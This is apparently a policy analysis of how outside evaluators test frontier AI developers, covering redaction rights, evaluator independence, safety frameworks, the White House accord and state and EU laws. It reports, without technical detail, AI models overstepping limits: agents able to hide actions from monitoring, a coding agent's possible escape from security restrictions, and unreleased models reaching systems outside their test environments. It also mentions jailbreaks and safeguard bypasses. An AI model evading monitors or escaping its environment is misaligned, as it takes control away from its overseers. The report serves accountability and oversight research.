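An evaluator can reach an honest conclusion and still be unable to publish it. A non-disclosure agreement like the one METR signed with OpenAI lets the developer cut a passage that describes how to get past a monitor. That is reasonable, but the developer can use the same power to cut facts that would merely embarrass it or help its competitors.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly still seeking strict control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed, according to the Reuters article in The Indian Express.

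Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides built a working relationship.

A trial period makes sense for security, because a new evaluator may not recognise which details are dangerous. But Anthropic could review drafts for secrets without having the right to approve the whole report. The approval rule also gives a new firm a reason to please Anthropic while the firm hopes to earn better terms. If the rule applies to Faculty, Anthropic will choose the evaluator, pay it and approve what it publishes. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

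OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But when METR and Redwood published their summary of OpenAI's monitoring two weeks later, they could not independently disclose redactions. They had done that work in the summer, so OpenAI may have improved its standard terms since then.

OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research is more specific. Apollo plans two public reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. Mowshowitz quotes a term under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction is hard to enforce because a damaging fact about a secret system is usually confidential too, so OpenAI can truthfully give confidentiality as its reason.

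Some tests never lead to a public report. Readers could allow for the missing reports if they knew how many tests had taken place, but companies and evaluators rarely publish a complete list.

Employees may also become more cautious about what they tell evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would limit what evaluators can learn and publish.

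### The conditions evaluators want

The researchers' letter about embedded evaluators came out on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, and had more than 200 signatures by October. The letter, as quoted in The Straits Times, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence: frontier AI companies should not own or govern it, it "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

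Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, given its joint group with Anthropic and the number of its staff who use Claude. A fixed payment from a developer could meet the letter's terms if the amount did not depend on the result. But an evaluator paid this way could still hope for a contract for the next report.

The signatories also want evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Six technology chiefs signed the White House accord 11 days after the letter appeared. The accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but leaves out how the reviews should work.

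In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a consortium that includes Transluce and METR, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. The same year, Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, and colleagues proposed that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate relative holds shares. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same rule.

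Shared conditions could strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided because the company controls the models and no uniform rules exist. If every qualified evaluator insists on the right to publish, a developer cannot avoid that condition by choosing another evaluator. But the conditions are voluntary, so an evaluator that needs the money or the access can still accept weaker terms.

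### Pooled fees

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex assessments. A separate administrator would collect the money, then choose and pay evaluators. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern it. Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that spending.

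They want a law to make the fees compulsory, and Meta's Oversight Board suggests why. Meta pays for the board, which reviews the company's decisions on user content, through a trust that Meta cannot revoke and that began with $130 million to cover six years. This protects the board from a sudden cut after an unwelcome decision, but the board still depends on Meta to add more money later.

A voluntary AI fund would have a similar weakness. Suppose five developers together contribute $100 million a year, and the largest pays $35 million of it. If that developer leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses over a third of its income, which hurts every evaluator it supports. Having developers pay several years in advance would reduce this risk but probably not remove it.

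Industries have sometimes pooled money for inspections without a law requiring it. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace the inspection body TÜV to this association. A boiler owner could lose his own factory in an explosion, but an AI developer may bear only a small part of the damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so it has less reason to pay for inspections.

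Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their medicines, while the Food and Drug Administration decides whether to approve them. This reduces the cost to taxpayers, and companies cannot choose their reviewer. An agency that relies on fees may still be lenient to keep good relations with the industry as a whole, but any single company can put less pressure on it.

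### Choosing the evaluator for the company

Having a third party choose the evaluator deals more directly with the evaluator's fear of losing the next invitation. If an administrator picks at random from three qualified evaluators each time, each has a one-in-three chance of the next job, whatever it wrote in its last report. In the earlier example, the evaluator would no longer lose four engagements for writing the harsh report.

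The lottery would have to be limited to evaluators with the relevant expertise, because an expert in biological weapons may know little about monitoring coding agents. Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators for defined kinds of work and have the administrator match them to each assessment. This gives the administrator some discretion, so its choices need outside scrutiny too.

Developers will object to admitting people they do not trust with their secrets. The concern is serious, but addressing it does not require letting companies choose their evaluators freely. A company could reject a candidate for a specific security reason or because the candidate works for a rival, and an independent arbitrator could decide whether the reason was good enough. Kalkar and colleagues propose such an arbitrator for disputes over access to information. They would also let evaluators conclude that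 there was too little evidence to judge, so that a company could not pass by withholding documents.

Assignment works less well if every evaluator on the list thinks alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on the close social and professional ties between evaluators and the staff of frontier developers. Both groups often share views about which AI risks matter, so three evaluators could be financially independent of the company and still overlook the same problem. Adding specialists from other fields to the list would help more than adding another organisation with the same background.

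### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of financial ties. They also want cooling-off periods, like the one-year wait for senior bank examiners, for people who move in either direction between developers and evaluators. These periods would keep people who leave a developer from judging systems they recently helped to build.

The drawback is that few people have the skills, and many of those who do have worked at frontier developers. After a two-year wait, a former employee's knowledge of a company's infrastructure might be out of date. A narrower rule would let former employees advise a team on how the company's systems work, but not write or sign the conclusions. People who hold shares in one developer could join evaluations of others until they were able to sell, although the shares may give them a reason to be harsh on its rivals.

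Waiting periods for individuals do not prevent a company from buying the evaluator. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. It later chose Goodfire as one of its four evaluators. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is some evidence that it values its independence. But an evaluator's owners may behave differently if they think a developer could make them rich. A contract could bar the developer from buying or investing in the evaluator for several years after an assessment.

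Evaluators should also avoid selling advice on how to fix the faults they find. After Enron, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI. A strict version that covered joint business with the developer as well as direct sales would force a firm like Accenture to choose between evaluating Anthropic and helping customers adopt Anthropic's products.

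### A right to disclose that text is missing

Letting evaluators report redactions takes fewer resources than the other remedies and requires no new institution. Anthropic has already given METR the right to challenge a redaction in public. Readers learn little from a bare statement that the company removed something, because the missing material could be a password or the main evidence. The evaluator should be able to say what kind of information is missing, who asked for its removal, and whether the conclusion still holds without it.

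Evaluators would have to routinely use their right to disclose redactions. If they mention redactions only when they are angry, each disclosure becomes an accusation and they will hesitate to make it. Including a short list of removals in every report, even when the list is empty, would keep disclosure from being a hostile act.

Such a list cannot reveal reports that are never published. To address this, Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their questions and methods before testing starts, and publish a short statement of the result and its limits after every assessment. The full report would go to the company and an oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the company needed to correct something. A developer could still keep its secrets from the public, but outsiders could count the tests that had started and ask what happened to those without a published result.

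## Whether companies keep their promises and act on results

A public list of tests would show what evaluators had examined, but not what the developer did about the findings. Frontier developers partly address this in their safety frameworks, which set out in advance when they will bring in outsiders and how they will respond to a dangerous model. However, much of the wording leaves both decisions to the company.

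### What the frameworks promise

OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In it, OpenAI promises third-party evaluations of a model's dangerous capabilities only if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". If a good biological test took six weeks and OpenAI planned to launch in four, it could truthfully call the test infeasible, even though OpenAI chose the launch date.

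OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has even looser wording on outsiders. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 makes a loose promise about testing and a firmer one about review.

| Framework | What outsiders would do | When the company has to involve them |
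|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Evaluate dangerous capabilities | If OpenAI deems it warranted, and testing is available and feasible |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Attack the safeguards | If OpenAI deems it warranted, and high-quality testing is available |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Help assess risks and safeguards | Never, since OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Test capabilities and alignment for a risk report | "As appropriate" |
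| Anthropic, July 2026 | Review a whole risk report and comment in public | If the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly |

Anthropic's promise of a full review depends on two judgements, that the redactions are significant and that the model is highly capable. Its chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees that helps oversee the company) can make the first judgement. Anthropic itself makes the second. One way a model can qualify as highly capable is if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace and automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

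The estimates of AI progress at Anthropic in autumn 2026 show how much can depend on that second judgement. Anthropic estimated 1.7 times the earlier pace and METR estimated about twice that pace. These estimates fall on either side of the threshold, though the policy sets further conditions. The trust can also request a review when neither condition holds, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

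Reviews under this policy are thorough but come late. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report, judge whether the public redactions were reasonable, and may criticise Anthropic openly as long as they keep its secrets. But they receive the report only after the chief executive and the responsible officer have approved it. It reaches them within a week of reaching the board, and they have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. It asks reviewers to suggest ways to reduce risk but does not promise to adopt them.

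At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and may ask for outside opinions. The company's leadership appoints the group, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's input. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. An outside evaluator can therefore influence a release at either company but cannot veto it.

Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because evaluators are scarce, tests go out of date quickly, and a minor update may not need a month of outside work. But it is easier to tell when a company has broken a precise promise than a promise to test "as appropriate". Anthropic's first policy, for example, required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, the company admitted that its latest round had finished three days late, according to the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay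 had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

### Scoring words and scoring conduct

Researchers have tried to measure how good these promises are and how well companies keep them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

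Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have improved a great deal by adopting existing practices.

The gap was widest in governance, including who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score there was 20%, while a company combining the best practices would have earned 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The immaturity of AI science can't easily explain these weaknesses, because other industries have had internal auditors for decades.

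Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, and they warn that companies may act differently. Some companies do more than they promise. Anthropic has let METR review risk reports when its policy did not clearly require it, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to several outside evaluators, although its framework left that choice to OpenAI. The scores are also becoming outdated because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

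In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour, using a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

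A company that scored zero here may still have had strong defences for its weights and not disclosed them, which is sensible for some security measures. The study therefore measures conduct that outsiders can see, and companies get credit for publishing their work as well as for doing it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded companies using 33 indicators in six areas, including written policies and actual practices. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The top grade was still a C+ in the December edition. A single grade is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether a company made weak promises or broke strong ones.

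A fair assessment needs both the number of promises a company kept and the share it kept, because the easiest way to keep every promise is to make very few. Suppose one developer makes ten specific promises about outside testing and keeps eight, while another makes two vague ones and keeps both. The second has a perfect record and the first a record of 80%, although the first kept four times as many promises.

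### When an outside finding changes something

Companies most often respond to an outside finding by fixing the problem. For example, OpenAI reported fixes for flaws that METR and Redwood Research had found in its internal systems, though the fixes have not been verified. CNA reports that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The researchers also found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions.

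Repairs matter, and outside evaluators clearly prompt some of them. They are also the least disruptive response for a company, since it can often fix a flaw without delaying a launch. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing and expected to find more after OpenAI's fixes, but OpenAI still released the model.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that a company that waited for a model with no jailbreaks might never release one. But it could still say, before testing starts, what result would make it delay a launch. For example, it might promise to wait if skilled testers can find a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours. Without such a limit, a company can find a reason to proceed after almost any result.

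Claude Fable 5 was frozen in June 2026 after Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. This is a well-documented case of a model being taken off the market because of an outside finding, but the freeze did not depend on any promise by Anthropic. The company considered the problem minor and might well have kept the model available if the decision had been its own.

OpenAI also wants time to fix flaws before the public hears about them. This is one of seven principles the company published for outside assessors in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The practice is normal in computer security, where researchers give a company time to fix a hole before disclosing it. It would be more useful to the public if the evaluator spent some of that time testing the fix and reported whether it worked.

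### Findings that came from inside

Some of the largest changes of 2026 followed discoveries by the company's own staff. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The following month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, also because of internal tests.

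OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, describes a similar decision about the original GPT-6 Astra. After more evaluations, the company concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking, which required stronger safeguards.

These decisions are evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a delay or extra cost in response to a bad result, but weaker evidence that it would do so when the result comes from an outside evaluator. Staff can raise a problem months before launch, whereas outside evaluators often start work after the company has set a launch date. Managers may also trust a result more when their own engineers can reproduce it.

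The Astra decision also shows how a company can depart from its plans without breaking a promise. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before it had a Critical model. A new version was in preparation in August 2026, but OpenAI's announcement of Astra's classification linked to the April 2025 version. Because OpenAI had stated only an expectation, critics have little basis for saying it broke a commitment.

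Outsiders rarely learn which evidence decided a release. Transluce, one of the four evaluators at OpenAI, plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results of its own safety tests when deciding whether a model is ready for the public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). If Transluce can compare the results with the decisions that followed, it could learn more about OpenAI's conduct than anyone could from reading the framework.

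### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, saying it considered the release experimental. It published a model card, a short version of a system card, in mid-April.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google told TIME magazine that it was honouring those commitments. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by UK AISI and other outside testers.

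Both sides had a case. People were already using the model, so calling it experimental did not protect them from any dangers it had, and they had no report to consult when they began. But under the Seoul text, companies are to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and they do not have to publish a report on the day of release. Google's reply did not settle the matter, because outside testers can check a model before or after its release, and the company did not say when they had finished.

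Google had disclosed more a year earlier. In its technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, it said that outside groups had used a February 2024 version of the model for several weeks and could turn the safety filters down or off. Google could have avoided much of the later argument by publishing a similar account, with dates, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

There is a similar argument over embedded evaluators at OpenAI, which had made two different promises. Mowshowitz thinks the November 2026 agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord, in which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments, but he does not think they satisfy Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Infobae reports that Apollo Research can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.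 Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and adequate protections were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. This was one of the strongest promises any developer had made. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that had passed a danger threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place.

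On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy without the general pledge to pause. The company now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

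The argument for staying in the race works only if a careful developer's safety research removes more risk than its models add. Suppose a careless developer alone would create an 8% risk of catastrophe, and the careful developer's models add two percentage points. If the careful developer stays and its research cuts the careless developer's risk to 5%, the total is 7%, so a pause would make the world more dangerous. If its research cuts that risk only to 7%, the total is 9%, and it should pause.

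Nobody has measured these numbers for real companies, and a developer that profits from continuing has a reason to overestimate its good influence. Anthropic has some protection against this. If comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. If it judges the risk from the industry as a whole to be high, it must also explain publicly how it compared itself with competitors, so an outside reviewer could challenge the comparison.

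The old pledge was also less absolute than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions specifically warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee accepts that many people had understood the policy as a way for Anthropic to bind itself, and expected some of them to be upset.

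A pledge to pause is most valuable when competition makes pausing expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because of that expense, before the feared situation had occurred. The pledge also gave the company a reason to finish its safeguards on time, since late safeguards could delay a model. However, a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives the public false comfort, and it is better to learn this before a crisis.

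The new policy has three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does.
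- If one rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

In April, the company added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances too.

The second promise requires evidence that companies do not usually have about each other. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant rivals and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, independently of the others. The chance of getting strong evidence about all four is about 41%, even if all four are careful. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether one of these promises applies.

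An outside evaluator with good access to several developers could confirm to each of them that the others had adequate protections, without revealing how those protections worked. Companies that worry about leaks might resist, but they would gain assurance about their rivals that they cannot get by testing only their own models. A developer could then agree to a costly delay with less fear that its rivals would use the time to overtake it.

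OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do this only if it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must say publicly that it is doing so and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit the damage, but two companies that each compared themselves with a careless third could both end up with weaker safeguards than they have now.

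### Who stays out

Competition would matter less if every developer took part, but many do not. The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. This promise was specific enough for anyone to check, unlike most promises about outside testing. Stelling and colleagues counted only 12 published frameworks late in 2025, so at least four of the original signatories had missed the deadline by many months.

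Some large developers publish a framework or sign pledges but have no agreement to hand over models. Meta was not among the five companies with US government testing agreements in May 2026. Such a company can still hire private evaluators and may have good results to show, but the public has less reason to expect that anyone outside the company tested a particular model.

Chinese laboratories are mostly outside these arrangements, although Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments. A Chinese developer has an obvious reason not to give an unreleased model to an American agency that works with intelligence services. Even between allies, the White House asked American companies in September to temporarily withhold new models from the British institute. Chinese regulators check public AI services themselves, so a model that no Western evaluator saw before release may still have been tested.

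Evaluators can study many Chinese models without an invitation, because the developers publish the weights. METR wrote its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen this way. Anyone with enough computing power can download these models, examine their internals and train them further. This gives an evaluator deeper access than METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developer cannot edit the report or withhold the next invitation. But the evaluator lacks inside information about training and security, and usually cannot start until the weights are public.

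The timing is a serious problem because nobody can recall an open-weight model. When Amazon reported the weakness in Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off for every customer. A developer that has published weights can take down its own copy, but not the copies on other people's computers. Users can also remove the filters around the model and train away its refusals, so a later patch protects only those who choose to install it.

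Developers that release weights therefore need to test more before release. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists further training as an example of what its tests should include when it plans to release a model's weights. OpenAI's staff did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model released in August 2025. They trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it, to see whether an attacker could raise it to the High level in biology or hacking.

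That work was expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the experiments. Over several weeks, the assessors studied records of the model's attempts and details of the training, and recommended improvements. This was a reasonable way to use scarce experts, and it gave them a chance to object before the release became irreversible. But they relied on experiments OpenAI had run. If OpenAI's staff had trained the model badly, the assessors might have noticed a flaw in the method, but they could not have measured how much more dangerous better training would have made the model.

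Even a good pre-release test can become outdated. If better tools later make a hosted model more dangerous, its developer can add safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model has to leave a safety margin for tools that do not yet exist, and an evaluator can only estimate how large that margin should be.

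## From voluntary pledges to legal duties

In most countries, a developer can legally release a model that no outsider has tested, even if it publishes the weights and can never recall them. During 2026, the White House responded to a series of AI incidents with another voluntary pledge. Several American states passed laws on independent review, and the European Union gained the power to fine the developers of the most capable models.

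### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document named after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft had agreed to government testing in May but did not sign the accord. Two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, had not agreed to testing in May.

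Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
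4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The promise about unintended access reflects recent disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that models had reached systems outside the test environment during tests.

The outside evaluator's task is only to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company designs a monitor to check 5% of its agents' actions, and the monitor does so reliably, an evaluator could truthfully report that it operates as intended, even if 5% is far too little. The wording also doesn't cover whether a model is too dangerous to release.

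The companies keep control of who evaluates their systems and how. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, and that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A broken public promise can still carry legal risk, because American consumer law forbids deceptive claims. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already contrasts the company's public assurances with its conduct. But when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out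 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses.

The signatories left open whether the steps in the accord should become law. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the line that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Biden administration's 2023 pledges had pointed more clearly towards legislation.

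### The deadlines set in December

The White House also set up an AI task force, which adopted its charter on 15 October. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including how to control models and hold someone accountable for them.

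On 3 December, members of the task force met the accord's signatories and agreed on dates. CNA (2026) gives the details from a White House statement, which lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
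- By the same date, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is complying with the accord.

Because the wording on the board meeting is softer, a company whose committee first met in March would have missed a target without breaking a promise. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, which is awkward because they may end up helping to write the standards they will later apply. If each company sets its own minimum, six auditors could reach favourable conclusions against six different standards.

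If "hire" means paying the evaluator, METR could not fill this role, because it accepts no money from AI companies. The text signed in September allowed for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and did not mention hiring, so an unpaid evaluator would seem to satisfy the original promise. It would be odd if the new deadline pushed companies towards evaluators who depend on them for fees.

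Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", though the same report calls it nonbinding. The dates make the promise easier to check, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced outside evaluators, so the deadline will probably change more at the other four companies.

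### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate those who check AI systems but do not require anyone to be checked. SB 813 lets California designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems against set criteria. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an organization qualifies by showing the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. The law's text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is only 1,669 words long, so much will depend on how the agency applies it.

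Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that California's new AI laws do not require any company to get an audit to do business in the state. A frontier developer can therefore still evaluate its own systems, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", says Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in the CBS article. She wrote the companion law, AB 1405.

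The state offers an incentive instead, because an audit may help a company limit its liability if its AI causes harm. Suppose a developer thinks a good audit would reduce its chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit from 5% to 3%. The audit is then worth $4 million to the developer, which will buy one if it costs less. But a developer that expects a bad report has little to gain, and the report might help the other side in court. The incentive therefore works best on companies that already have good safeguards.

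Connecticut is trying a similar approach under a law passed in May 2026. The state can select up to five IVOs for a pilot, and a company whose system they verify can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Courts in both states will need to distinguish demanding reviews from lenient ones. Otherwise, a company could gain legal protection by hiring the least demanding approved evaluator.

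AB 1405 imposes a duty on auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a covered AI audit in California must register with the state. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would probably fall outside this definition unless some state law depended on the result.

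The independence rules bar an auditor from taking the work if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and from evaluating its own earlier work. The auditor also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. These rules would make it hard for Accenture to carry out a covered audit of Anthropic while the two run a joint business group. Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help a court or regulator reconstruct what they knew.

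On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies and of developing a "kill switch" for AI that the government could verify.

California has made outside review compulsory for one kind of product. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits. The state was evidently willing to order audits when it had a specific group to protect and a specific kind of product to regulate.

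### Europe's optional code and binding law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models, to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show the European Commission that they meet the law by other means. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

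As Charnock and colleagues quote it, that chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluations are in addition to the developer's own tests and address systemic risks such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

The code excuses a developer from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for a particular risk, as an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference; the exception then covers only that risk. The second is when the developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call, and could not appoint any.

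Both exceptions are reasonable. Repeating a full biological test for a minor update would waste the time of scarce experts, and a company cannot appoint people who don't exist. But the developer initially judges that its new model is no more dangerous than the old one, and an outside evaluator could usefully check that judgement. The exception for failed searches also gives a reluctant developer some reason to offer terms that good evaluators will reject, so the Commission would have to examine the terms offered as well as the search.

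The law behind the code gives the Commission powers that American and British testers lack. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. Where necessary, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that ignored the code's rule on external evaluators could therefore be fined, but only if the Commission showed that the company had broken the act itself.

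### Illinois requires an audit

Of the American state laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues list, only Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have their work audited. It became law in July 2026, and annual audits of large developers start in 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies.

The audit checks whether a developer complied with the law, which does not necessarily involve testing a model. Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The developer's duties include publishing a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the developer promises outside testing only "as appropriate" in its framework, an auditor could find that it complied in a year when no outsider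 tested anything.

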